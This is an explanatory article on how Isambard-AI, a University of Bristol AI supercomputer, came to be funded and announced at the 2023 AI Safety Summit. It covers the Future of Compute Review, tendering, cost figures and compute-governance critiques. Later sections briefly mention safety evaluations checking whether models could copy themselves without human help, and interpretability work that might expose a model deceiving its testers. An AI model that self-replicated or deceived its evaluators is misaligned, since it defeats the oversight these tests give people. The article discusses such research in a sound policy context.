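# Isambard-AI: how Britain's public AI supercomputer came to be announced at the 2023 AI Safety Summit

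## From a review of computing to an announcement at Bletchley Park

Isambard-AI is a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol for artificial intelligence research. It is named after Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the Victorian engineer who designed the city's suspension bridge. On 1 November 2023 Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced £225 million for it at the AI Safety Summit. At the two-day meeting, held at Bletchley Park, governments, companies and researchers discussed the risks of the most powerful AI systems.

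Ministers had already named Isambard-AI and its host on 13 September, seven weeks before the summit announcement, in the UK government's *Bristol set to host UK’s most powerful supercomputer to turbocharge AI innovation*. They did not give a price or name a supplier, and said only that the machine would have "thousands" of chips. In November, the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* added the £225 million, the choice of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) as builder, and a count of about 5,000 Nvidia chips. It also announced a link to Dawn, a smaller supercomputer at Cambridge with just over 1,000 Intel chips. Together the two machines would form the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a national pool of computing for AI researchers.

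Donelan's ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), led the project. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research, handled the grant. Ministers promised priority access to the supercomputer for the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team under the investor Ian Hogarth that studied the dangers of the most advanced models.

### Compute, chips and precision

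British policy papers of the period call this kind of computing power "compute". The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), or the Review, defined it as processing power, memory, storage and networking assembled at scale for tasks beyond everyday computers. An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the calculations AI needs. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, whereas a central processing unit (CPU) handles a wide variety of work. Isambard-AI uses Nvidia's GH200, a "superchip" that joins one CPU and one GPU.

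Engineers measure a supercomputer's speed in flops, the number of arithmetic operations it completes each second. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, and an exaflop is a million trillion. An exascale computer reaches at least one exaflop, conventionally measured at 64-bit precision.

Precision here means the number of binary digits the machine uses for each number. Sixty-four bits hold about sixteen significant figures, which many scientific simulations need. Eight bits can distinguish only 256 values, but neural networks tolerate coarse arithmetic well, and a chip can do far more of it per second. So the same machine has two very different speeds. In *UK Government invests £225m to create UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* (2023), HPE promised well over 200 petaflops on Linpack, a standard 64-bit test in which a computer solves a very large set of linear equations. It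 also promised over 21 exaflops of "AI performance", about a hundred times as much, from the same 5,448 chips.

*Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), the Bristol team's own account of the project, identifies the larger number as performance at 8-bit precision. It puts each GPU at roughly 4 petaflops at that precision, which gives just under 22 exaflops for 5,448 GPUs. At 64 bits, it classes the machine as "pre-Exascale". The distinction matters because the government was planning a true exascale computer at the same time, and the two projects shared a budget line.

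### A review and a budget

Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, launched the Review at London Tech Week on 13 June 2022 and chose Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, to lead it. The brief, set out in the UK government's *Chancellor launches review of UK’s advanced computing at London Tech Week*, was to work out what compute Britain would need over the next decade, how to provide it at reasonable cost, and how it could support the ambition of becoming a "Science Superpower", and it did not include AI safety among its goals.

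Ghahramani's panel published its report on 6 March 2023. It proposed an exascale computer, built in phases by 2026, and a separate AI Research Resource (AIRR) of at least 3,000 top-specification accelerators. At the time, British researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs, the leading AI chip of the previous generation. The panel wanted the AIRR first, in summer 2023.

Nine days later, in the UK government's *Spring Budget 2023* (2023), the Treasury committed "in the region of £900 million" to the exascale machine and the AIRR together, subject to the usual business cases, without dividing the sum between them. When an MP asked for a timetable, the science minister George Freeman replied on 22 March that details would come once those business cases had concluded (Freeman, 2023, in *ICT*). The approvals were still going on in May, according to *UK Exascale comes a big step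 closer* (2023) by EPCC, the Edinburgh supercomputing centre that hoped to house the exascale machine.

### How Bristol got the machine

At the start of July 2023, the operators of Britain's supercomputers were asked whether they could supply space, power and staff for a large AI facility within twelve months, far quicker than normal. Bristol replied in mid-July with a proposal for 3,000 GPUs, the panel's minimum. DSIT held its first call with the university on 18 August. After what McIntosh-Smith and colleagues describe as a few weeks of rapid discussions, it asked for the largest system that the available 5 megawatts could power.

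Bristol could say yes because it was already building something similar. The first two Isambard computers were housed at the Met Office in Exeter, but that was no longer an option for the third. To avoid putting up a building, the team had chosen a modular data centre, made of prefabricated units that have their own power and cooling equipment, arrive by lorry and stand on a concrete base. Isambard 3, which the University of Bristol priced at £10 million, was a CPU machine much smaller than Isambard-AI. It was due to go into one of these units in a car park at the National Composites Centre, on a science park at the edge of the city. The car park had room for another data centre and up to 5 megawatts of power, and planning permission there took eight weeks, compared with at least six months in the centre of Bristol.

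The number of GPUs rose from 3,000 to 5,448 because DSIT's request replaced a target number of chips with a power limit, and HPE and Nvidia had to work out how many would fit under it. Five megawatts shared among 5,448 chips is about 920 watts each. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected each chip to draw possibly more than 600 watts, leaving the rest for networking, storage and cooling. Liquid cooling kept that overhead low, and the GH200 uses less energy to move data between CPU and GPU than a conventional pairing does. Space was nearly as tight as power, at about 550 square metres, so the design packs 440 GPUs into each of twelve cabinets, which hold 5,280. The other 168 are in a first phase housed with Isambard 3.

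The panel had based its figure of 3,000 on existing supply, foreign investment and the needs of large training runs. Nobody seems to have made an equivalent estimate for 5,448. The government wanted as much computing power as it could get, and the electricity supply to a car park limited it to that number.

Officials seem to have had a bigger machine in mind early on. On 20 August, two days after DSIT's first call with Bristol, the *Telegraph* reported that an order for up to 5,000 Nvidia GPUs was believed to be at an advanced stage (summarised in Rosenvinge, *UK to spend GBP100 million on artificial intelligence chips*). DSIT replied that it had not decided who would provide the hardware.

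### A tender, a grant and a vote

On 13 September, the day ministers named the machine, the University of Bristol sent its request for proposals to a list of pre-approved suppliers. Its procurement notice, *Isambard AI* (2023), gives the dates. Suppliers had just two weeks, until 5pm on 27 September, to design a system worth £175.9 million before VAT and reply. Only HPE, the supplier of Isambard 3, replied. The university finished its evaluation on 2 October and told the suppliers the result in mid-October.

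McIntosh-Smith and colleagues date the contract award to mid-October, and the contract notice gives 18 October as the date of conclusion. But the university published that notice on 10 November and described the contract in it as "ready for signature". When Donelan announced the supplier at Bletchley Park, it had won the contract but apparently not yet signed it.

The funding was arranged just as late. The Treasury's money reached the project under an agreement of 23 October between UKRI and its sponsoring department, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description*, a schedule to the grant. The university's executive board backed the project unanimously the same day, and two committees examined it on the 24th. On the 25th, a week before the summit opened, the trustees met by video at 9.30am and within an hour and a half had voted unanimously to accept the grant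 and proceed with the HPE contract. Their minutes, the University of Bristol's *Meeting of the Board of Trustees* (2023), show that they discussed legal, financial, cyber and delivery risks, but the university has blacked out most of the detail as commercially sensitive.

In September, ministers had announced only who would host the machine and that they intended to build it. The tender, the funding agreement and the trustees' consent followed within seven weeks. This doesn't prove that officials were working to the date of the summit, since the July canvass had already specified a machine within a year and the panel had asked for the AIRR by summer. But the paperwork was complete enough for an announcement only days before the summit.

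### What each sum paid for

At least seven figures for the cost of the project are in circulation, and they cover different things.

| Sum | What it covers | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| About £900 million | The exascale computer and the AIRR together | UK government, March 2023 |
| £100 million | The AIRR as first planned | UK government, November 2023, with a date of March 2023 |
| £300 million | The first phase of the AIRR: Isambard-AI and Dawn | UK government, November 2023 |
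| £225 million | Government funding for Isambard-AI | UK government, November 2023 |
| £175.9 million, without VAT | The HPE contract | University of Bristol, November 2023 |
| Over £200 million | Isambard-AI's hardware, with its data centre, power and cooling plant | McIntosh-Smith and colleagues, 2024 |
| Over £300 million | Isambard-AI's hardware plus five to six years of running costs | McIntosh-Smith and colleagues, 2024 |

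The £900 million was not the price of the Bristol machine, although Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported a "£900 million ($1.1bn) supercomputer". The mistake is understandable, because £900 million was the only figure in the September announcement.

The two sums of £300 million are also easy to confuse. The government's covers two computers, while the Bristol team's covers one computer for its whole working life. Of the government's sum, £225 million was for Bristol, which leaves £75 million for Dawn and anything else in the first phase. The Bristol team's hardware figure is consistent with the contract, since £175.9 million plus VAT at 20 per cent is £211 million. The remaining £100 million or so is mostly for electricity, followed by the support team. The £225 million is harder to reconcile with these figures. The grant schedule lists utilities, security and staff among the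 costs that the grant will meet for five years of operation, but £225 million is well short of the team's total for hardware and running costs. Neither the university nor the government has published a breakdown that explains the difference.

In November the government described the AIRR's budget as "tripled" from £100 million "announced in March 2023", and UKRI, in *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, traced the same sum to the Spring Budget. But the sum is not in the Budget report, where the paragraph on compute gives only the combined £900 million and the table of policy decisions has no line for the AIRR. It is also missing from DSIT's summary published the day after the Budget, *Government commits up to £3.5 billion to future of tech and science*, where the only £100 million is for Innovation Accelerators, a programme of regional research projects. A separate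 £100 million, announced on 24 April, was start-up money for the Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the Frontier AI Taskforce, as the minister Paul Scully confirmed in an answer to Parliament (Scully, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*).

The £100 million figure for the AIRR seems to have first appeared publicly in the *Telegraph* on 20 August. DSIT did not confirm it at the time, and said that the AIRR's funding was part of the £900 million (Carter, *UK to Spend £100M on Chip Procurement Amid AI Computing Race*). As late as 26 October, when asked in Parliament about additional money for AI, the minister Viscount Camrose cited the £900 million as the source of the investment in Isambard-AI (Camrose, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*).

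Officials may well have provisionally budgeted £100 million in March without publishing the figure. "Tripled" would then be true of the internal budget, but "announced in March" would still be wrong. On 1 November, ministers also did not say whether the extra £200 million was new money or a larger share of the £900 million. Camrose's answer the week before suggests it was a larger share, but is not conclusive.

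### Ten times and thirty times

The November announcement contained two multiples, one of which was that Isambard-AI would be "10 times faster" than Britain's fastest computer at the time. That computer was ARCHER2, the national research machine in Edinburgh, which EPCC rated at 19.5 petaflops. Isambard-AI was to deliver over 200, a little over ten times as much. Both are 64-bit figures, and ITPro's *UK supercomputer boom as HPE and Dell receive funding* made the same comparison on the Linpack test. The claim was a sound forecast for a machine that had not yet been built.

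The headline's "30 times more powerful" refers to public computing capacity for AI, so ARCHER2, which runs on CPUs, is not a useful baseline. The government compared the two new computers with the UK's "current largest public AI computing tools". UKRI also counted both machines when it promised at least a thirty-fold increase in the country's AI supercomputing capacity. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues attribute about the same increase to Isambard-AI alone, measured against everything the country had before.

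None of them showed the calculation, but a rough version is possible. Slides from late 2023 by STFC, the part of UKRI that led on the AIRR, are titled *Design Specifications for AI Research Resource (RR)*. In them, the Bristol team equated its first 168 chips with about 500 A100s for AI work, or roughly three A100s per chip. At that rate, 5,448 chips are worth about 16,000 A100s. That is thirty times the capacity of a facility with 540 A100s, and the largest British systems had a few hundred GPUs each. The panel had put the whole national stock at just under 1,000 A100s, which makes the multiple for the country closer to sixteen, before adding Dawn. Comparing peak speeds at 8 bits would raise the multiple, since the A100 cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and that may be how the Bristol team reached thirty for the country as a whole.

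## The case for public AI computing: the Future of Compute Review and its critics

Ministers took the idea of an AIRR from a panel of five people who knew computing and the technology business well. The chair, Zoubin Ghahramani, was a machine-learning researcher. The UK government's *Independent expert panel appointed for Future of Compute Review* (2022) gives the careers of the other four: Anne Trefethen, a professor of scientific computing at Oxford; Graham Spittle, dean of innovation at Edinburgh and a former IBM executive; Shaheen Sayed, head of technology for Britain and Ireland at the consultancy Accenture; and Sue Daley of techUK, the industry's trade association. Their biographies mention no work on AI safety, though Daley's job covered digital ethics. Ghahramani came closest to the field, since he had been founding deputy director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence,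 a Cambridge institute that studies the effects of AI on society, according to the government's launch notice.

The terms of reference, which the technology news site The Stack quoted at the launch, required the panel to treat compute as a strategic resource for the whole economy. The panel also had to decide whether the government had any reason to intervene in the market and, if so, whether it should provide the computers itself. Its call for evidence, open until 5 August 2022, contained twelve questions, which The Stack reprinted in *HMG wants your views on the "future of compute"*. Most were about users, supply and access, but question 7 was about the risks of increasingly widespread compute and how to reduce them. This gave people worried about advanced AI an opportunity to raise their concerns, and at least two groups did.

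### Why the market would not be enough

Large computers are expensive, go out of date within five to seven years and carry technical risks for the first buyers. The Review's panel concluded that private investors would therefore supply too little of the most powerful equipment, that access to it would be unequal, and that the wider economy would gain little. The countries that led in computing had all used public money and long-term planning, and the panel wanted Britain to do the same.

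Researchers could instead rent compute from commercial cloud companies, as almost all AI businesses did. The panel wanted them to rent more, but did not think renting could replace public machines. Some research needs very fast links between chips, or uses so much data that transferring it is a burden. Some researchers also said that the cloud cost too much, although the panel conceded that cheaper options were becoming more common. Companies sometimes offered free computing time, as Nvidia did to universities and the NHS on its Cambridge-1 supercomputer. The panel called such access ad hoc and preferential, and did not think important public research could depend on it.

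The panel gave no price for a GPU-hour on a public machine to compare with the rental price. It published benefit-cost ratios of 6.5 to 19.5 for three earlier computers, but none of them was a public machine for AI. Heim and Anderljung (2022) had asked whether researchers would do better with money they could spend on compute, staff or data, in *Future of Compute Review*, their evidence to the panel for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an Oxford nonprofit. They saw reasons to supply the computers directly, because university purchasing is slow and a national buyer can negotiate lower prices, but they wanted the panel to find out whether the savings were large enough. The panel left that to a later business case and suggested renting cloud capacity first as a pilot.

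### The evidence of a shortage

In November 2022 Britain had 1.3 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity and no machine in the top 25. ARCHER2 had dropped six places that year to 28th. Britain had tied with Japan for second place in 2005, behind the United States, but by 2022 it was tenth. These rankings use the 64-bit Linpack test, so they are more relevant to the case for an exascale computer than to the case for the AIRR.

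The panel measured computing capacity for AI by counting chips. British researchers had 984 A100 chips, with 456 in Tursa, 320 in the Cambridge machine CSD3 and 208 in Baskerville. Leonardo in Italy had 14,000 and Perlmutter in the United States had 6,000, though AI researchers shared both machines with the rest of science. Meta had used 21,400 A100s in 2022 for AI alone.

The managers of the British machines reported that most were full or oversubscribed. ARCHER2 had averaged 88 per cent use since its launch, and anything over 80 per cent is close to the practical maximum. CSD3 had allocated all its time six months ahead. DiRAC, the physics network that includes Tursa, was 120 per cent oversubscribed. These figures are good evidence of a queue, but weaker evidence of how much more compute Britain needed. Most academics use public machines for free, so there would be a queue almost however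 large the machines were. The panel admitted that it could not measure unmet demand, because public facilities did not routinely record the bids they turned down and cloud companies published no usage figures.

The review's most concrete example came from chemistry. In 2020, researchers at Imperial College London and DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, introduced a way to approximate solutions to the many-particle Schrödinger equation, which determines how molecules behave, with neural networks. The work depended on a grant of 850,000 GPU-hours on JUWELS Booster, a German supercomputer. According to the panel, British public facilities could not have supplied that much, industrial partners could not open their own systems, and the cloud was too expensive and its chips too loosely connected. The GPU counts support the first point, since even with the GPUs Britain had by 2023, the project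 would have needed all of Tursa, the largest of the three systems, for 78 days.

The panel also warned that the shortage was driving AI researchers out of universities and out of the country, but described its evidence as anecdotal. A survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, casts some doubt on this. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say their need for compute was growing faster than their access to it, yet most did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for a company.

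### Recommendation 6 and the 3,000 accelerators

The sixth of the panel's ten recommendations led to Isambard-AI, and techUK's *Spending Review 2025* also links the two. Besides the 3,000 accelerators, the panel wanted the AIRR to offer important datasets and skilled staff. Both academic and commercial users would have access. Any AI researcher in Britain could use individual accelerators for small experiments, as in Canada. Larger projects would compete for time in frequent calls open to any British organisation. The panel also wanted accelerators in later public machines, from the exascale computer down to university clusters.

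The panel's deadline of summer 2023 was only months away. The panel knew that large systems take longer to buy and build, and suppliers had told it to allow about eighteen months for an exascale machine. It therefore proposed renting cloud computing in the meantime, which was probably the only way to meet the deadline.

The panel published no formula for the figure of 3,000, but it compared the target with two large language models trained by teams that included academics. BLOOM, a multilingual model, had taken 384 A100s four months on a French public supercomputer. GLM-130B, by Chinese academics and a start-up, had taken 768 A100s at least two months. Counting a month as thirty days and GLM-130B's training as two months, each model took about 1.1 million GPU-hours (384 × 120 × 24 and 768 × 60 × 24).

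| Project | GPU-hours | Days on all 984 British A100s | Days on 3,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry project on JUWELS Booster | 850,000 | 36 | 12 |
| BLOOM | About 1.1 million | 47 | 15 |
| GLM-130B | At least 1.1 million | At least 47 | At least 15 |

These times hold only if every chip works on one job without losses, which the 984 could not have done from three sites. Even so, 3,000 accelerators could have trained a model on the scale of BLOOM in just over two weeks, or in about six weeks on a third of the machine, with the rest left for other users. That fits the panel's aim of serving small experiments and large training runs at the same time. It would also have suited the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, which was planning a British language model for the public sector.

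The target of 3,000 accelerators was small by the leading companies' standards. The panel reported that Anthropic, an American AI developer, had suggested the US public sector would need around 100,000 top-specification GPUs to compete with private laboratories. The AIRR would have had 3 per cent of that number. Bristol eventually got 5,448 GPUs, or about 5 per cent, though these are newer and faster chips. Britain's smaller size hardly narrows the gap, because training a model takes as much compute in either country. The panel also estimated that the compute used to train frontier models doubled every five to six months, so a fixed target would halve in relative size over that time. The planned accelerators would have let British academics repeat the largest academic projects of 2022, but not keep up with the leading companies.

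### What the panel wrote about risk

Most of the Review is about growth and science. The panel cited an estimate, for instance, that research using large amounts of AI compute could double the rate of productivity growth. AI safety comes up only briefly. In the chapter on users, the panel observed that some academics had to rely on companies for compute and lost independence as a result, and added in one sentence that this had implications for oversight and safety.

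The chapter on infrastructure contains a stronger claim, that Britain "lacks the agency to steer the development of frontier AI" in line with its values and objectives because it has too little compute. This is an argument about national influence, which could be used to make AI safer. But the panel did not explain how, and its own comparisons make it doubtful that 3,000 accelerators would give Britain much influence.

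In the one passage on risk, a few paragraphs later, the panel noted that AI research was increasingly dual-use, meaning it can serve harmful as well as useful ends, and that applications needing a lot of compute posed new risks. It said the government "may wish to consider" how such research gets ethical and safety oversight. The government could also use its compute spending to support existing plans for checking and regulating AI, including research into technical ways to monitor who uses compute to train and run advanced systems.

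None of the ten recommendations acts on this passage. They cover strategy, coordination, wider use, exascale computing, the cloud, AI compute, sustainability, skills, security and foreign partners. The ninth calls for a "risk-based approach", but only to cyber security and data protection.

### A missed opportunity?

Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (2023), welcomed the AIRR, which several of them had supported in evidence to the panel. But they called the Review a missed opportunity to lead in compute governance, which means overseeing AI development through rules or conditions on the use of large amounts of compute. Jess Whittlestone worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and Shahar Avin at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their co-authors included Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung, who had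 written GovAI's evidence, and Girish Sastry, who worked at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk presented the text as a joint response by all four organisations. GovAI, however, attached a notice saying that the views were the authors' own, so the response may not represent OpenAI's official position.

Heim and Anderljung had set out the reasoning seven months before the panel reported. AI models tend to perform better the more compute is used to train them, and more capable models can do more good and more harm, so the amount of compute is a rough guide to how much care a project needs. Training data quality matters too, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Whittlestone and colleagues added that compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or talent because it is centralised, easy to count and hard to copy. A rule that applied only above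 a very high compute threshold would leave almost all research and business unaffected.

Compute is only a rough guide to risk, as one of GovAI's own examples shows. Heim and Anderljung described scientists who set a drug-discovery AI system to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least, and got new candidates predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Such a specialised system needs far less compute than a large language model, so a high threshold would miss it. Evasion is another difficulty. In February 2024, four of the five critics, as part of a larger group, published *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). According to a Cambridge summary by the Bennett School (2024), group member Haydn Belfield accepted that determined users would find ways around restrictions, and the team warned of a black market in untraceable chips.

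The critics offered the government four ideas to explore. The first was tiered access to the AIRR, under which projects wanting more compute would have to show they would use it responsibly, or accept outside review. GovAI argued that compute is scarce and the government has to choose between applicants anyway, so it can weigh their precautions along with their science. The idea would have fitted the panel's design easily, since large projects already had to apply through a separate call.

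Two of the ideas were about private computing. Companies would report training runs above a very high threshold to the government, starting with a voluntary pilot and possibly moving to licences later. Compute suppliers would have to check who their largest customers are, as banks do to prevent money laundering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently accepted the principle of reporting, writing that governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale.

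Finally, the critics wanted the AIRR to give academics access to the frontier models that companies had already trained, as well as compute.

Whittlestone and colleagues slightly overstated their complaint when they wrote that the panel had not addressed how to govern the use of compute. The panel had suggested research on monitoring compute and wanted public systems on which companies could share their models securely with selected users, which is close to the critics' last proposal. But it made these suggestions in the body of a long report, and the critics were right that no recommendation followed from them.

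The narrow remit is only a partial excuse. AI safety was not among the panel's goals, and a review of public investment was an odd place to design licences for private companies, especially with a white paper on AI regulation on the way. But the panel had asked about risk in question 7 and received answers. Tiered access and access to existing models also concerned how to run the AIRR, which the panel itself was proposing. The American plan for a similar resource, published shortly before the Review, did provide for ethical review, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023).

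The panel had even received a safety argument for the machine itself, in *Future of compute review*, a separate submission by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022), who included Jack Clark and Jared Mueller of Anthropic. It asked for more academic compute, especially for researchers working on beneficial applications and on AI safety and security, and argued that academics with their own compute could hold commercial research to account. Its other half proposed monitoring and governing the use of compute. The panel recommended more compute for academics, but based its case mainly on competitiveness and only suggested the monitoring.

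### Do safety researchers need a supercomputer?

Whittlestone and colleagues valued a national computer partly because academics could use it to scrutinise frontier models. The critics thought access to existing models might be a more direct route to the same goal. Most of the expense of a frontier model lies in training it, and the companies had already paid for that. If they let academics query their models through an API, a connection that lets outsiders use a model while it stays on the company's computers, the academics could test them for dangerous or deceptive behaviour without owning any GPUs. The critics asked for both this access and the AIRR.

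Some safety research does need hardware. An API returns a model's answers but usually not its internal workings, so researchers who want to find out why it behaves as it does must run a copy themselves. Heim and Anderljung pointed out that BLOOM, with its 176 billion parameters, takes more than 350 gigabytes of memory just to run, far more than an ordinary computer has. But they also said a single Nvidia server with eight GPUs would be enough. Many universities would struggle to pay for that server, which cost upwards of $199,000 at its release, but it is still far smaller than the 3,000 GPUs in Recommendation 6.

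Researchers need more compute when they have to train models as well as examine them. The panel noted that researchers want to know how training data shapes a model's behaviour, and the surest way to find out is to change the data and train again. Access through companies also depends on their goodwill. Clark (2024), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, told a committee of the US Congress that drawing on industry's models was "necessary but not sufficient". His company, Anthropic, gave safety researchers free or subsidised access, but every query cost it money, its staff had to train the users, and it had no good way of judging which projects deserved support. He wanted public computers large enough to study the safety of existing large models. Clark had an interest in this, since public provision would take over some of Anthropic's costs, but the problems he described are real for anyone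 who relies on a company's help.

Researchers can test how a finished model behaves through an API, and can examine the inside of a model like BLOOM on a server or a small cluster. Only repeated training of large models requires anything on the scale of the AIRR. Neither the panel nor its critics estimated how many GPUs British safety researchers would need for such training.

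## The case for the machine as a tool for AI safety: the government's framing

In 2023 the government began to hire its own safety researchers, who, like academics, might use the AIRR. Ministers built their safety case for Isambard-AI around these new hires. When Ian Hogarth took charge of the Frontier AI Taskforce in June, DSIT employed one full-time frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. By the end of October, the Taskforce's research team had a combined 150 years of experience.

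### Why a government might want its own machine

The companies that build the most advanced models also run most of the safety tests on them, and outsiders cannot verify the results. In its first progress report, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or companies would be "marking their own homework". DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the November paper that turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI), added that companies' safety research followed no common standard and that only governments had the sensitive knowledge needed to test for some national security threats.

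This is a good argument for having researchers in government, but it does not yet show that they need a supercomputer. The leading companies had promised the Taskforce deep access to their models, and testers can query a model through an API. ARC Evals, a non-profit that became one of the Taskforce's partners, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to assess whether their models could copy themselves and adapt without human help.

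The Taskforce wanted compute for work that goes beyond questioning a model, and named fine-tuning and interpretability as examples. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of chosen examples to change its behaviour. Safety researchers can use it to find out how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards, or whether the model has a dangerous skill that ordinary questions don't reveal. Interpretability is the study of how a model works inside. Researchers record the numbers a model computes while producing an answer and look for patterns that correspond to particular concepts or steps of reasoning. If these methods became reliable, they might expose a model that was deceiving its testers even though its answers looked harmless.

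According to Alam (2024), the project's chief technology officer, four of Isambard-AI's GPUs have 384 gigabytes of memory between them, just enough to run BLOOM, which needs about 350. Fine-tuning a whole model in the usual way takes about eight times as much memory as running it, because the computer also has to track how each parameter is changing. For BLOOM that is about 2,800 gigabytes, or about 30 GPUs, which is less than 1 per cent of Isambard-AI. Interpretability can need far more if researchers repeat an experiment on many models, or at many stages of one model's training.

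In September, the Frontier AI Taskforce was getting its compute with help from No10 Data Science, a team in the prime minister's office, and did not mention Bristol. In its second report, on 30 October, the Taskforce wrote that access to models was "only one part of the picture" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). It described a "compute divide" between industry and everyone else, and said Isambard-AI would let it run more compute-intensive research, such as large-scale interpretability experiments. It did not give the size of these experiments or the number of GPUs they would need.

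A powerful machine could also help the Taskforce recruit researchers. The Taskforce called recruitment its hardest challenge, since it could not match AI companies' salaries, and it wanted its staff to have the same resources as they would at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. A researcher used to thousands of GPUs would probably hesitate to take a job with access to only a few dozen.

The weak point in the case is that fine-tuning and interpretability work on a government computer require a copy of the model. The companies had promised "deep model access", but neither Taskforce report mentions an agreement to hand over the parameters of their best models, which are among their most valuable secrets. Without those parameters, the Taskforce could still use Bristol's GPUs to study openly available models and develop better tests, which could make its researchers more expert and less dependent on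 industry for their methods. But it would have to test the companies' models on the companies' terms, so Isambard-AI could not by itself give the government an independent check on the most advanced models.

### Two announcements, seven weeks apart

The UK government presented the machine quite differently in its press releases of 13 September and 1 November.

| | 13 September 2023 | 1 November 2023 |
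|---|---|---|
| Headline | A supercomputer to "turbocharge AI innovation" | British AI supercomputing "30 times more powerful" |
| Purpose in the opening sentence | To "drive pioneering AI research and innovation" | To "analyse the safety of advanced AI models" |
| Safety work | "Potential and safe use" of AI, in the second paragraph | Safety analysis in the opening sentence, then testing of safety features |
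| The Taskforce | One mention, at the end of Donelan's quotation | First user named, with priority access |
| Specific dangers | None | Bioweapons and cyberattacks |
| Scientific uses | Scientific discovery in general | Drug discovery and clean energy; on Dawn, fusion, healthcare and climate modelling |
| Donelan's ambition for Britain | "At the forefront of AI development" | "World-leader in AI safety" |
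| The summit | Last paragraph | Introductory bullet points |

In September the government treated safety as a minor point. In November it put safety first, though it still mentioned science. It also made a less obvious change to its account of what users would do with the machine. In September it said the machine would be able to train large language models like those at the forefront of AI. In November it left this out and wrote about analysing advanced models instead. Both are legitimate uses of a public computer, but only analysis fitted easily with a summit about the dangers of AI.

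Rishi Sunak, by then prime minister, also cited safety, writing on X that the investment would give British scientists the tools to make the most advanced models safe, as the news site Rappler reported on 1 November.

The people building the machine had other priorities. The University of Bristol's *Unprecedented £225m investment to create UK's most powerful supercomputer in Bristol* (2023), published the same day, began with the money and the machine's speed, then turned to large language models, robotics, big data, drug discovery and climate research. HPE published much the same text. Both versions included a paragraph on the Taskforce's priority access, but it came well down the page and repeated the government's wording almost exactly, so the government probably supplied it. The university quoted five people besides Donelan, from its own staff, HPE, Nvidia, the National Composites Centre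 and the GW4 group of universities, and none of them mentioned safety.

UKRI's statement fell somewhere in between. It promised the Taskforce priority access, but also traced the AIRR to the Review's sixth recommendation. It included a different quotation from Donelan, in which she called Dawn a "catalyst of scientific discovery" as well as a boost to Britain's position in AI safety. She evidently saw no conflict between the two purposes, and a machine with thousands of GPUs can serve both until demand exceeds the available computing time.

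### Did the promise of priority bind anyone?

On 2 November the government transferred its promise of priority access to the new machines from the Taskforce to its successor, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). It announced this in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and DSIT repeated it in its paper on the institute. In the same paper, however, DSIT gave Isambard-AI as its first example of how Britain was seizing the opportunities of AI, listing it just before NHS trials of AI for detecting breast cancer.

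None of these documents defines priority access. It could mean a fixed share of the machine, a place at the front of the queue, or the right to interrupt other work in an emergency. Running continuously, 5,448 GPUs provide about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year (5,448 × 24 × 365). The government could have called either 1 per cent of that (under half a million hours) or a quarter (almost 12 million) priority access.

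The grant documents are a better place to look for a commitment than a press release. According to the University of Bristol's published project description, the grant pays for building the machine and then for support to enable "research that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety". The same sentence also covers research by universities, non-profit organisations, the wider academic community and public bodies, with the Taskforce mentioned only in brackets as one of those public bodies.

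The access principles in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* similarly list AI safety research as the machine's first purpose and general research, again including the Taskforce, as its second. They ban commercial use, but they do not reserve a share of the machine's time for safety research or define what priority means. The university has published only an excerpt from the terms, with several clauses missing, so the unpublished text could reserve such a share.

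The excerpt omits at least one access principle. *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity* (Williams and Alam, 2024), a set of slides from an April 2024 workshop, summarises the full grant obligations and includes a principle that UKRI would manage access and have "discretion as to use and prioritisation". Its diagram of the system also shows AISI separately from the ordinary allocation schemes, alongside shares for the university and the National Composites Centre. This suggests that officials planned a separate route for the institute, but the slides do not show its size.

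The rules for users do not address AI safety. Under its *Resource Management Model*, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, the university centre that runs the machine, leaves the size of each project's allocation to the body that awards it. The centre prioritises quick access to small amounts of compute over keeping every GPU busy, but this policy applies to all users and is unrelated to safety.

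UKRI has discretion over AISI's time on the machine. DSIT sponsors UKRI and pays for the machine, so ministers could give AISI as much time as they liked without needing a clause in the grant. They could also give it very little without breaking any published term. The commitment to fund safety research was written into the grant, but the promise of priority depended on the continued goodwill of DSIT and UKRI.

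The published rules may rule out some research on the dangers that ministers named. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* bar users from work classified above OFFICIAL, the lowest of the government's three security levels, and require them to share useful results with the public. Research on a model's general behaviour can meet both conditions, but detailed tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon might well not. DSIT had argued that national security tests depend on very sensitive knowledge. Unless AISI had a separate agreement, it would have had to run the most secret of those tests elsewhere.

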